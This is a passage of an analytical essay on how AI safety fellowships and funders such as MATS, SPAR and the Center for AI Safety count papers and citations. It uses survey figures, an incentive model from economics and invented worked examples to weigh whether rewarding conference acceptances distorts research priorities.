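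The most common type of publication (45%) was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers share work informally. Such posts can be careful and influential, but they don't need approval from conference reviewers and wouldn't count in a tally of papers at the main conferences. MATS therefore used a much broader definition of publishing in its early years than a university department would.

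The survey also asked what difference the program had made, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is easy to agree to, because it is hard to rule out that a mentor, an office and a stipend mattered. Respondents also reported smaller effects, with 10% saying that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% saying that it had made the quality "much higher". Alumni could not check what they would have written without the program, and those who enjoyed it may have overestimated its effect.

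MATS reported jobs before publications in this report. It began with the 49% of respondents who were working or interning in alignment and the 29% who were researching it independently, then covered job applications, papers, collaborators and new organizations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, was one of the organizations whose founders credited the program.

It also reported a possible harm that a paper count would not show. One respondent was working on AI capabilities, and MATS later disclosed two more whose answers came too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage in building a language model. They may well have published safety papers before taking those jobs.

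Some alumni described a paper as a way to get hired. One wrote that a workshop paper from the program "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions) and strengthening their résumés (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills should help someone do useful safety work whether or not they publish, while a better résumé mainly helps them win a job over another applicant.

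### The running totals

MATS advertises totals for the whole program and has updated them at least twice since autumn 2025. The earliest figures in the table come from its call for cohort 9, the next from its call for summer 2026, and the latest from its main page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which features a paper from August 2026.

| Date | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
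| Applications due October 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| Applications due January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| August 2026 or later | 220+ | 19,000+ | 59 |

In about a year the number of papers nearly doubled and citations more than tripled. New research explains only part of this growth, because older papers keep collecting citations. The definition of a paper may also have changed. The 2025 figure was for papers on arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post work without peer review, while the later figures are for "papers" and "research publications". A total that includes preprints doesn't depend on reviewers' decisions the way a count of conference acceptances does.

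The totals also give little indication of how much of each paper a fellow wrote. One of the papers featured on the main page, about language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, one of them listed as a fellow. MATS's page for its summer 2024 cohort includes the paper on RE-Bench, a test that compares AI agents with human experts at machine learning research. That paper has 23 authors, one of them a fellow, and 53 citations. The same page includes a paper on a new way to train sparse autoencoders, the interpretability technique mentioned earlier, which has three authors, two of them fellows, and 48 citations. Each paper adds one to the count, although MATS presumably had much more to do with the last.

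The summer 2024 page groups different kinds of achievement as the cohort's notable outputs: research accepted to NeurIPS workshops, "contributions to" a paper that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024, and the founding of Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. A workshop acceptance is far easier to get than a best-paper award. Work on the award-winning paper must also have started before the summer program, because ICML had chosen its 2024 papers before a summer cohort could have written one. The retrospective on the spring 2024 extension credits Decode Research to that cohort instead, so new organizations, like papers, can be counted twice.

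### What MATS tells its donors

MATS listed papers fourth among its success stories in an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, written mostly in 2023 and 2024. This suggests that donors don't judge it mainly by its papers. The companies and research groups that had hired alumni came first, followed by the organizations alumni had founded and the grants they had won. MATS named seven papers without giving a total, then listed research agendas that fellows had helped to develop.

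When recommending a grant to Catalyze, which planned to help people start AI safety organizations, Kidd disclosed a conflict of interest on Manifund because "funders may assess MATS' impact on the basis of alumni achievements". Catalyze might help MATS alumni become founders, which would make MATS look better. A program can be tempted to inflate the number of organizations its alumni start, just as it can with publication counts.

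The program's largest known supporter, Open Philanthropy, also seems to have been paying for people. Its *MATS Research* records a grant of $3,382,029 for cohorts 6 and 7 under "capacity building", its category for increasing the number of people and organizations working on a problem. Open Philanthropy had classed its NSF grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The category does not show how staff decided to renew support, and they may have read the papers closely.

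A simple calculation suggests that papers alone would be a poor reason to fund MATS. In a reply to *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. MATS's main page lists 631 participants and just over 220 papers, or about 0.35 papers per participant. At that rate, a donor would pay about $117,000 per paper, and many of the papers had co-authors whom someone else paid. This estimate is rough because it combines a recent cost with a historical average. The spending is easier to justify if the fellow then works on safety for ten years.

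### SPAR and the wider field

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is a part-time, remote program run by the nonprofit Kairos. Participants work with a mentor on a three-month project. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. SPAR participants have less time for their projects than MATS participants do, since most also have a job or are studying for a degree.

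Yet SPAR gives conference papers more prominence. In a longer version of its spring 2026 call, SPAR listed past participants' achievements, starting with "Published at NeurIPS and ICML", followed by cash prizes, jobs in AI safety and lasting collaborations. SPAR's notice for its December 2025 demo day, where participants present their projects, also put ICML and NeurIPS acceptances first, ahead of coverage in *TIME* and job offers.

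Neither phrase distinguishes main-track papers from workshop papers. Including workshop papers could raise the count considerably for three-month, part-time projects. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* adds that "Most projects in SPAR result in papers". If that held for a single round of 130 projects, the round would yield more than 65 papers, compared with the roughly 220 that MATS reports over four and a half years. SPAR is probably counting preprints and workshop papers.

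People outside the programs have tended to ask about careers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is an independent analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. It used LinkedIn profiles to find where they worked, and AI tools combined with human judgment to decide which jobs counted as AI safety.

The table compares the order in which these sources present results.

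| Source | Comes first | Follows |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, donation appeal, mostly 2023–24 | Hires | New organizations, grants, papers |
| MATS, 2024 alumni survey | Jobs | Publications, collaborators, new organizations |
| MATS, call for applicants, 2025 | Jobs | New organizations, papers and citations |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | Papers and citations | Jobs, new organizations |
| MATS, main page, 2026 | Papers | Jobs, new organizations |
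| SPAR, demo day notice, 2025 | ICML and NeurIPS papers | Press coverage, jobs |
| SPAR, call for spring 2026 | NeurIPS and ICML papers | Prizes, jobs, collaborations |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | Jobs | |

MATS's publicity moved papers ahead of jobs in 2026, after listing them behind jobs in the 2025 call. That might reflect a change in priorities, or just that 19,000 citations are better advertising than 5,200. The publicity is also aimed at applicants, who want to know whether they will finish with something to show an employer and can quickly see that from the name of a famous conference.

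Job figures are ambiguous too. In January 2026, Kidd said that 80% of alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, but this included independent researchers living on grants. The LinkedIn analysis could only cover people who mentioned their fellowship online, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention it.

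## The case for counting conference papers

A funder can want researchers to publish without counting their papers, so supporters of counting have to show both that papers in demanding venues are useful and that counting them helps a funder get more of that benefit. Most have argued for publishing and said little about counting. Their reasons concern the quality of outside review, recruiting established researchers, newcomers' careers, and the effort of comparing grants.

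### Outside reviewers catch weak work

Much early safety research appeared on LessWrong and its companion site the Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote on posts, and many share the author's assumptions. In the comments on *Publish or Perish*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, one supporter of peer review wrote that people easily mistake work posted there for progress when reviewers would have "quickly demolished" it as a repeat of research the author hadn't heard of. Another reader gave the example of forum users applying the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had tried it before. A reviewer from that field would probably have told them about the earlier work.

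A commenter on *Review AI Alignment Posts* thought that forum readers seldom engage with the details of a paper and often don't know enough machine learning to judge them, whereas academic reviewers generally do engage with them and know enough to judge them. Someone who replied doubted that academic reviewers do this in practice.

The fullest statement of the case for mainstream publishing is Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of forum posts by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside. They had a low opinion of conference reviewing and cited a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same tenth of its submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, which is not far below the 77.5% expected from random decisions.

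Hendrycks and Woodside still preferred peer review to "trial by upvote", partly because researchers take more care over a paper when they expect anonymous strangers to criticize it. That extra care helps even when reviewers choose the wrong papers, but it mostly improves how well researchers carry out a study. A reviewer can catch a faulty experiment without asking whether the question has anything to do with AI risk.

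Formal review can also come from outside machine learning conferences. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They called peer review "a crucial public good" that is in short supply because reviewers get little for doing it. A follow-up with the same main title, *An Alignment Journal*, criticizes forums for lacking depth and filtering, and describes conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. The journal pays its reviewers, and under a tentative schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if the reviewer submitted it a week early. Each accepted paper appears with a reviewer's summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

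MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was opening to all authors on October 22, 2026. That month it listed four manuscripts under review, two of which had no reviewers yet, so it is too early to judge whether paid review works better.

The Alignment Journal's editors want very different research than the main conferences do. They decline benchmark papers without review, along with studies of attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory, according to the journal's statement of scope (*The Alignment Journal*). In 2024 ICML accepted two benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) lists among the Center's main achievements of the year. One, HarmBench, tests how well models withstand automated attempts to make them misbehave, and the other measures hazardous knowledge. The journal's editors would probably have declined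 both. A funder who believes safety research needs outside review still has to decide which outsiders to trust, and counting only papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR means choosing machine learning researchers.

### Papers bring established researchers into safety

Hendrycks and Woodside cared more about who would control advanced AI. They expected experiments on the most capable systems to become so expensive that very few people would decide what to study, and in 2022 they thought most leading researchers had little sympathy for safety. In their view, interesting problems might win these researchers over, but money alone wouldn't, and neither would warnings from critics who had contributed nothing to the field. They therefore wanted safety researchers to turn their worries into well-defined tasks with measurable progress, and to publish good work on them where leading researchers would respect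 it.

They also expected most methods to become outdated quickly. Hardly any safety technique from the late 2000s would have been usable by 2022, but a researcher who started working on safety in 2009 might have been a professor with students by then. On this view, a paper can be worth funding for the people it attracts, even if nobody uses its method five years later.

This argument reverses the usual complaint about mainstream incentives, because it counts a paper's appeal to mainstream reviewers as a success. It assumes that the people the paper attracts go on to work on problems that matter for safety. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with only an indirect link to risk can drift when people who don't share its original purpose take it over. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) to keep it on course.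 A funder can't tell from a paper count whether anyone is doing that.

Outside researchers did start publishing on AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers at the main conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to one automated classification based on titles and abstracts. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organization or funder on the project's list.

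But earlier safety papers may not have drawn them in. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a veteran of arguments about AI risk recalls being surprised by how few AI researchers took up the subject out of curiosity, and attributes the field's interest to "the practical utility of alignment methods for large language models". Both explanations could be partly right, since researchers with a new commercial reason to study alignment would already have had methods and benchmarks to use.

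Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, still publishes this way. Its *Work overview*, which features a paper from April 2026, describes "publishing our findings at top conferences" as part of its research strategy. In 2024 the Center also held social events at ICML and ICLR that drew an estimated 200 or more researchers, though attendance is weak evidence that anyone changed their research topic.

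### Papers give newcomers a credential

As described earlier, MATS fellows often saw their publication record as an obstacle to a safety career. Supporters of publishing think they are right to worry. One commented on Krueger's post that early-career researchers find it "hard to be taken seriously without some more legible record". The Alignment Journal's founders similarly complain that workshops don't provide a formal publication that counts toward a career.

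Conference papers matter most as a credential when the people hiring know little about safety, as may be the case in a university computer science department. If a safety researcher becomes an assistant professor there, the job would probably otherwise have gone to someone outside the field, so the field gains a professor and, over time, that professor's students. At a safety nonprofit, a paper mostly affects which safety researcher gets the job. The case for counting papers is therefore much stronger for doctoral students who hope to become professors than for fellows who want to join an existing safety team.

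Publishing also takes time. One critic in the discussion thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve their other useful work. The harm would be greater if it changed what they chose to study. The critic saw no reason to think that nearly everyone was misjudging the value of publishing in the same way.

One defender of counting papers argued that researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little, because they do the work of writing a paper while most of the benefit goes to other people. This is probably the best argument for counting papers rather than merely welcoming them, because a count can reward authors for benefiting others.

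Counting conference papers to encourage publication works only for researchers whom nobody else rewards for publishing. An independent researcher who lives on grants and writes forum posts may well publish too little. A doctoral student already needs papers to graduate and find work, and a safety funder who adds to that pressure may get the same research split into more papers. Many safety programs support both kinds of researchers and would apply the same count to them.

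### A common count makes grants cheap to compare

A critic of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, pointed out in *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* that decision-makers "do not have time or often the ability" to master every technical area, so they need some way to rely on other people's judgment. Peer review has spread to almost every academic discipline, and governments use it where they can, which the critic took as evidence that it is hard to improve on. Hendrycks and Woodside defended citations on similar grounds, saying they knew of no better measure of influence that could cover thousands of researchers who don't know one another.

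A grant officer could count the papers from forty projects in an afternoon but might need weeks to read them. The counts would give the officer a rough comparison between two programs.

The Center for AI Safety lends researchers a cluster of 256 A100 chips, which are processors used to train and run AI models. If every chip ran throughout 2024 and each hour on a chip was worth $1.50, the computing time was worth about $3.4 million. The Center credited the cluster with 77 papers that year, or about $44,000 per paper. The earlier estimate for MATS was about $117,000 per paper.

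The cluster appears cheaper per paper than MATS mostly because the two programs pay for different things. The Alignment Journal's founders put the full cost of a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries. Somebody else, often a university, paid the salaries of most researchers who used the cluster, while MATS pays for training people as well as producing papers. Cost per paper is more informative for comparing two computing clusters, or successive years of one program.

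Some supporters of peer review for safety research would object to counting the papers that pass it, and the two positions are consistent. An earlier proposal, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, expected no "publish-or-perish dynamics" as long as publication in the journal wasn't tied to jobs or funding. A funder who compares grants by their papers ties publication to funding, and the argument from newcomers' careers depends on tying it to jobs.

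### The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster

The cluster is a useful test of these arguments because its main purpose is to make research possible, and the Center reports its results largely in papers. By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had received more than 4,000 citations.

These figures show that people used the cluster and that other researchers noticed the results. This is useful to know because an expensive machine can easily sit idle. Some of the users also belong to academic machine learning, the field Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to reach. The Center for AI Safety names 16 professors among the researchers it supports, nine of them assistant professors.

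The average of about 37 citations per paper can be misleading if a few papers received most of them. Hendrycks and Woodside calculated that, among papers published at 12 major conferences in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8%. If the cluster's papers followed the same pattern, one paper would have about 2,100 of the 4,000 citations, and the bottom half would average about two each. The cluster's papers are newer, and their citations may be less concentrated. A funder would still learn more from a list of the ten most cited papers than from the total.

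The total also isn't a count of conference acceptances. The Center did not say how many of the 109 papers appeared at the main conferences, at workshops or only as preprints. Its web page doesn't help, because it labels the listed papers as under review, even one that the Center says won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023.

The larger uncertainty is what these researchers would have written without the cluster. The Center says that the work would otherwise have been "computationally prohibitive", which is plausible for an academic who needs to train or attack a large model. But some users could have rented chips, found a collaborator at a company, or run a smaller experiment and published a slightly weaker paper. Their papers still count in full toward the cluster's total. The published figures are consistent with the cluster being responsible for about 44 papers, if 40% depended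 on it, or about 11, if 10% did.

The cluster supported 77 papers in 2024, compared with 32 in all earlier years. This growth doesn't show how much difference the cluster made, because the same automated classification found that safety papers at the main conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Center could learn more by checking what the applicants it turned away went on to publish. If they published similar papers at a similar rate, the cluster made little difference. The comparison would probably overstate the cluster's effect somewhat, because the Center presumably accepted the stronger proposals.

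The Center has better evidence for some of its own research. It reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This use is an outcome, but a paper count gives HarmBench the same weight as a benchmark that nobody used.

### Why a count of safety papers is different

One objection is that universities and companies already pay people to publish, so a safety funder who rewards papers is paying for something already plentiful. Krueger's post suggested making researchers' funding conditional on "legible outputs". One reader asked what a dozen more people on those terms would add to the thousands already working under them. Another replied that the thousands "are not being funded to produce the right kinds of outputs".

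If a program admits only safety projects, its researchers can't raise its publication count by writing about faster image generators. They can still choose the most publishable question within safety, but the program has already excluded most of machine learning.

How well this holds depends on who decides what counts as safety. The Center refers cluster applicants to the topics that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It may also accept other subjects if applicants justify their impact on safety. Applicants have an incentive to overstate that impact, because free use of the cluster would help almost any machine learning project.

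Even the recommended topics are broad. They include adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), which was already well known in mainstream machine learning. Hendrycks later explained that he and his co-authors wrote the list for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

One paper from the cluster proposes new ways to detect Android malware. The rules allow this under Hendrycks's view of safety, since Pragmatic AI Safety included using machine learning for cyberdefense. But a funder who fears losing control of advanced AI would probably value the paper much less than a funder who worries about cybercrime. Another paper found that a language model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that "B is A". That finding could help people predict how models will behave, or help a company make them more capable.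 The Center's own researchers have found that scores on many safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability, so even a sincere safety label may not show whether a paper represents progress in safety or in capability.

People also disagree in good faith about what counts as safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warn that tying safety too closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues more broadly that a discipline's boundaries affect how its members evaluate research. A program that defines safety broadly will also report more safety papers than one that defines it narrowly, even if their researchers do identical work.

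A program can make it harder to apply the AI safety label too loosely by asking applicants to name the risk they expect to reduce and explain how. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to this kind of analysis. Reviewers can challenge a written explanation, though a skilled applicant could write one for a project they had already planned for other reasons.

The Center now accepts new outside applicants only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. Another funder has therefore already judged whether the applicant's work belongs to the field, which is a better safeguard than the applicant's word. But this check happens when researchers apply for access, and a project can change a lot before it becomes a paper. If the Center wants to count only safety research, it could have people other than the authors classify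 the finished papers, and publish how many they disagreed about.

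## The case that counting papers recreates mainstream incentives

Critics argue that a funder who rewards papers accepted at the main conferences lets conference reviewers decide much of what it funds. Those reviewers hold the mainstream preferences that the funder meant to offset.

This argument applies only where papers help researchers get something, such as a renewed grant or a place in a program. It also assumes that what reviewers like differs from what lowers risk, since otherwise following reviewers would do no harm.

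### Why a measured task crowds out an unmeasured one

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that tests measure and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

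In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure (t₁) and one that it can't (t₂). The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is measurement error. It pays αx + β, where α is the reward for each unit of measured performance and β is a fixed wage.

In the simplest version, both tasks are equally tiring, so the worker cares only about total effort. An extra hour on the measured task earns α and an extra hour on the other earns nothing, so if α is positive, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task. If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and divides the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the worker still does some work for a fixed wage.

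They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. This may explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry would neglect details that are hard to write into a contract.

A safety funder that counts accepted papers doesn't measure how well researchers work out which questions matter most for AI risk, or whether they pursue those questions even when the answers will be hard to publish.

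These two tasks don't have to be perfect rivals. In a more general version of the model, the best reward for the measured task is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The worker's dislike of risk (r) and the variance of the measurement error (σ²) shrink the best reward but don't change its sign.

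Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gains 1 from extra effort on publishing and 3 from extra effort on the unmeasured task. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.2, the numerator of the formula is 0.4, and the funder should offer a modest reward for papers. If the ratio is 0.5, the numerator is −0.5, so the funder would ideally penalize papers. Researchers could avoid a penalty by not submitting anything, so in practice the funder would do best to offer no reward. But if the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and the funder should reward papers more than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

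Supporters and critics of counting papers disagree partly about whether working toward publication helps good research or takes effort away from it. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that researchers take more care when they expect anonymous reviewers, which suggests that publishing and good research help each other. Critics are concerned with the choice of topic, because a month spent on one question can't be spent on another. Both could be right, in which case rewarding papers would produce more careful studies of less important questions.

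### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. A researcher can choose between two topics:

- **Topic A** has a standard benchmark. A month of work yields 0.5 acceptances and 1 unit of safety value.
- **Topic B** has no benchmark. A month of work yields 0.1 acceptances and 3 units of safety value.

If the researcher weights each acceptance by w and each unit of safety value by v, a month on topic A is worth 0.5w + v and a month on topic B is worth 0.1w + 3v. The researcher picks topic A if w is more than five times v.

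Suppose universities and employers already give this researcher a w of 4v. Topic A is worth 3v a month and topic B is worth 3.4v, so the researcher picks B. A safety funder then starts considering acceptances when it renews grants, which raises w by 2v, to 6v. Topic A is now worth 4v a month and topic B 3.6v, so the researcher switches to A. Over a year, the funder gets about five more acceptances and 24 fewer units of safety value.

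The effect on a whole program depends on how many researchers are close to switching. The next table assumes 100 researchers whose values of w are spread evenly between zero and 10v, and a funder who adds v to each.

| | Before the funder's reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on topic A | 50 | 60 |
| Researchers on topic B | 50 | 40 |
| Acceptances per month | 30 | 34 |
| Safety value per month | 200 | 180 |

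Acceptances would rise by 13%, while the safety value of the research would fall by 10%. A funder who saw only the acceptances would probably conclude that the reward was working.

The example assumes, as critics believe, that the more publishable topic is less valuable. If topic A yielded 4 units of safety value instead of 1, it would be the better choice for both papers and safety, and rewarding papers would do no harm. The example also keeps total effort fixed, though a reward might make some people work harder.

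### Topics that are hard to publish on

Researchers can publish more easily on a problem that has a shared test for comparing methods and a venue whose reviewers know the subject. A problem with neither takes longer to turn into a paper, so rewarding papers discourages people from working on it.

Such work is also hard for outsiders to find. Arb Research tries to include early-stage research in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, but acknowledges that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning topics that people can already write papers about. A funder who used the review to look for neglected topics could miss the ones that are hardest to publish on.

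In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth described how such topics disappear. He compared most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his main example, two newcomers called Alice and Bob each join a program like MATS or get a short grant.

Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. He has some small results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any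 problem likely to determine whether humanity survives. But such progress is very hard to measure, and Bob's results are easy to see.

This kind of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose a field starts with 50 people like Alice and 50 like Bob, and each year 90% of the Bobs stay but only half of the Alices do. After three years, about 36 Bobs and 6 Alices are left, and the share working on the harder problem has fallen from 50% to about 15%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker responds to a reward by moving effort between tasks. Selection can change the field even if nobody chooses a topic to please a funder, so evidence that individual researchers ignore such rewards wouldn't refute Wentworth.

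His argument doesn't depend on conference papers either, because Bob's output could be a forum post or a simple demonstration. A funder who stopped counting papers but still renewed grants for visible progress would have much the same problem. Counting acceptances adds the requirement that conference reviewers like the result.

Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and linked to other posts that argue for it. He acknowledged that under his selection model the easy problems might be the right ones, so a reader can accept the model without accepting that assumption.

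Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Bob might be right. One called Wentworth's dismissal of debate overconfident, arguing that theoretical objections to a method don't rule out an imperfect version that people improve by trial and error. Another said theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and guessed that persisting with doomed approaches had done as much damage as working on easy ones. An independent check on progress would help with that, though it needn't come from a conference.

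A third commenter compared safety research with capabilities research, where some people had dismissed neural networks as a distraction from real intelligence. They recalled that GPT-2, an early language model, was unpopular with many academics, and that hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. The commenter was defending incremental research, but these examples also support critics of paper counts, because a funder who relied on academic opinion would have undervalued the work that mattered most.

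Wentworth partly agreed with this commenter about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He thought selection there was not too bad, and the field could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected it to have. Interpretability researchers publish many papers, so even by his standards, a topic can be publishable without being a dead end.

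A similar argument took place in the comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024), a MATS report on what employers want. One commenter wanted funders to move substantial money from established research to promising newcomers who would tackle the core difficulties independently. Another replied that no topic is under the streetlight "until someone builds the streetlight", and urged researchers to look for ways to test neglected ideas. This commenter also expected funders to be more willing to pay for philosophical or mathematical work if it produced experimentally testable predictions. On this view, whoever builds the first good test for a neglected topic makes it easier for others to publish on it, but receives credit for at most one paper under a publication count.

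Wei Dai took the criticism further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), arguing that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving the problems they can see may therefore make dangerous systems arrive sooner, while the problems they don't understand remain. If so, work on the more visible problems could have negative value, in which case each switch from B to A in the worked example would lose more than 2 units.

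However, Dai was writing about what is obvious to leaders and policymakers, who may know nothing about a problem that conference reviewers understand well. A paper can also bring an obscure problem to the attention of leaders and policymakers, which would be valuable by Dai's reasoning.

### Projects that fit the calendar

Rewarding papers also affects how long researchers spend on a question. As described earlier, MATS staff saw conference deadlines shape what fellows worked on. A fellow who needs a paper for the next grant application has good reason to avoid a question that might take three years to answer.

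One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions, and that Einstein took about ten years to develop one idea. These examples are weaker than they look, because we don't remember the people who spent ten years on an idea that failed. Another commenter noted that if good work shows no clear results for years, funders will find it hard to decide whom to fund and to persuade anyone else to pay.

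A defender of MATS in the same discussion thought that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding without six-month grant deadlines. This would give fellows time for questions that take longer to answer, but somebody would still have to choose the fellows before seeing any results. If funders chose them by their past papers, the pressure to publish would come earlier.

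Counting papers also gives researchers little reason to report failures. One commenter recalled that cognitive neuroscientists wasted much effort repeating studies whose null results nobody had reported. The commenter thought that alignment researchers probably underreport failures too, but noted that their field lacks the journal gatekeeping that filters out null results elsewhere. A funder who counted only conference acceptances would introduce some of that gatekeeping. A researcher who spent six months finding that a method doesn't work could save several others the same six months by posting about it, but the post wouldn't count.

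### Selection on past papers

People with many machine learning papers have already learned what machine learning reviewers like. A program that scores applicants on their publications, as MATS did in two cohorts, will tend to admit more of these people, even if it never counts what they publish afterward.

Wentworth wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thought they could see ways to approach the hard problems. In his view, a doctorate in machine learning doesn't give people the same general technical skill. A physics postdoc might have a dozen papers but none at NeurIPS, so a reviewer who counted only papers at the main machine learning conferences would rank them below a doctoral student with one such paper.

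One commenter disagreed that the field needs physicists, and thought the rarer qualities were creativity, good judgment and a willingness to remain confused for a long time. A publication list is unlikely to reveal that willingness. Programs may also have good reasons to select for machine learning skill, since many safety experiments require it. Some MATS mentors use practical tests of that skill, which don't depend on what conference reviewers liked.

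Wentworth also blamed university effective altruism clubs for supplying too many ordinary undergraduates. A commenter giving the MATS perspective replied that only about 20% of recent MATS scholars had been undergraduates, and that safety student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. These figures undercut his account of where researchers come from, at least for MATS, but not his account of which ones funders keep.

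Other critics think fellowships concentrate too much on research. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025) pointed to a shortage of routes into other safety work. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cited a review by Weronika Żurek which suggested the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators, grantmakers and people who build up the field. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programs in 2026. If a program trained ten good grantmakers and they published nothing, a paper count would record no results.

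### Competition between programs

Programs also compete for money. MATS advertises an h-index for the whole organization, which may lead donors to expect similar figures from other programs. That would strengthen the incentive for staff to favor mentors who publish reliably. Anuar Kiryataim Contreras Malagón warned in a 2026 forum post that funders' methods of evaluating safety research have a blind spot, and that distributing much more money through the same methods would enlarge it.

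Donors have little else to compare. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 talent programs. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about results. A program can therefore gain more by publicizing an impressive total than by finding out whether it makes a difference.

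But most of the headline figures she criticized were about jobs. LASR Labs, for example, told prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. Programs do seem to compete on figures like these, but paper counts may not be the most important ones.

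Large donors may also know more than the public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact. If so, the totals on MATS's website may have had little effect on Coefficient Giving, MATS's largest known supporter. The investigations are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much weight Coefficient Giving's staff gave to papers. Kidd also warned that near-term proxies for reducing existential risk "might be highly misleading", though he considered simple tallies of placements, papers and new organizations useful.

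### What a funder's count adds

Universities and employers already count papers, so researchers would feel drawn toward publishable topics even if no safety funder counted papers. Companies also have their own preferences. Wentworth imagined the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers and adopting the ideas that seemed more compatible with racing ahead. Critics of counting papers therefore have to show what a funder's count adds to these pressures.

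In the worked example, half of the 100 researchers would choose topic A without the funder's reward, and another 40 stay with topic B despite it. Only the ten whose w was already between 4v and 5v change topics, and they account for the whole loss of 20 units a month.

Doctoral students who hope to become professors are probably well past the point of switching. Independent researchers who live on safety grants are more likely not to have reached it, because universities have less influence on their future. The case for counting is also strongest for these researchers, as explained earlier. Counting papers could therefore lead them to share more of their work, but also to work on less valuable questions.

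A funder who stops counting papers avoids adding to the pressure to publish, but does nothing to offset it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed wage will follow the employer's wishes because neither task pays more than the other. But a researcher on a fixed grant still has a reason to favor papers, which improve their chances of getting the next job.

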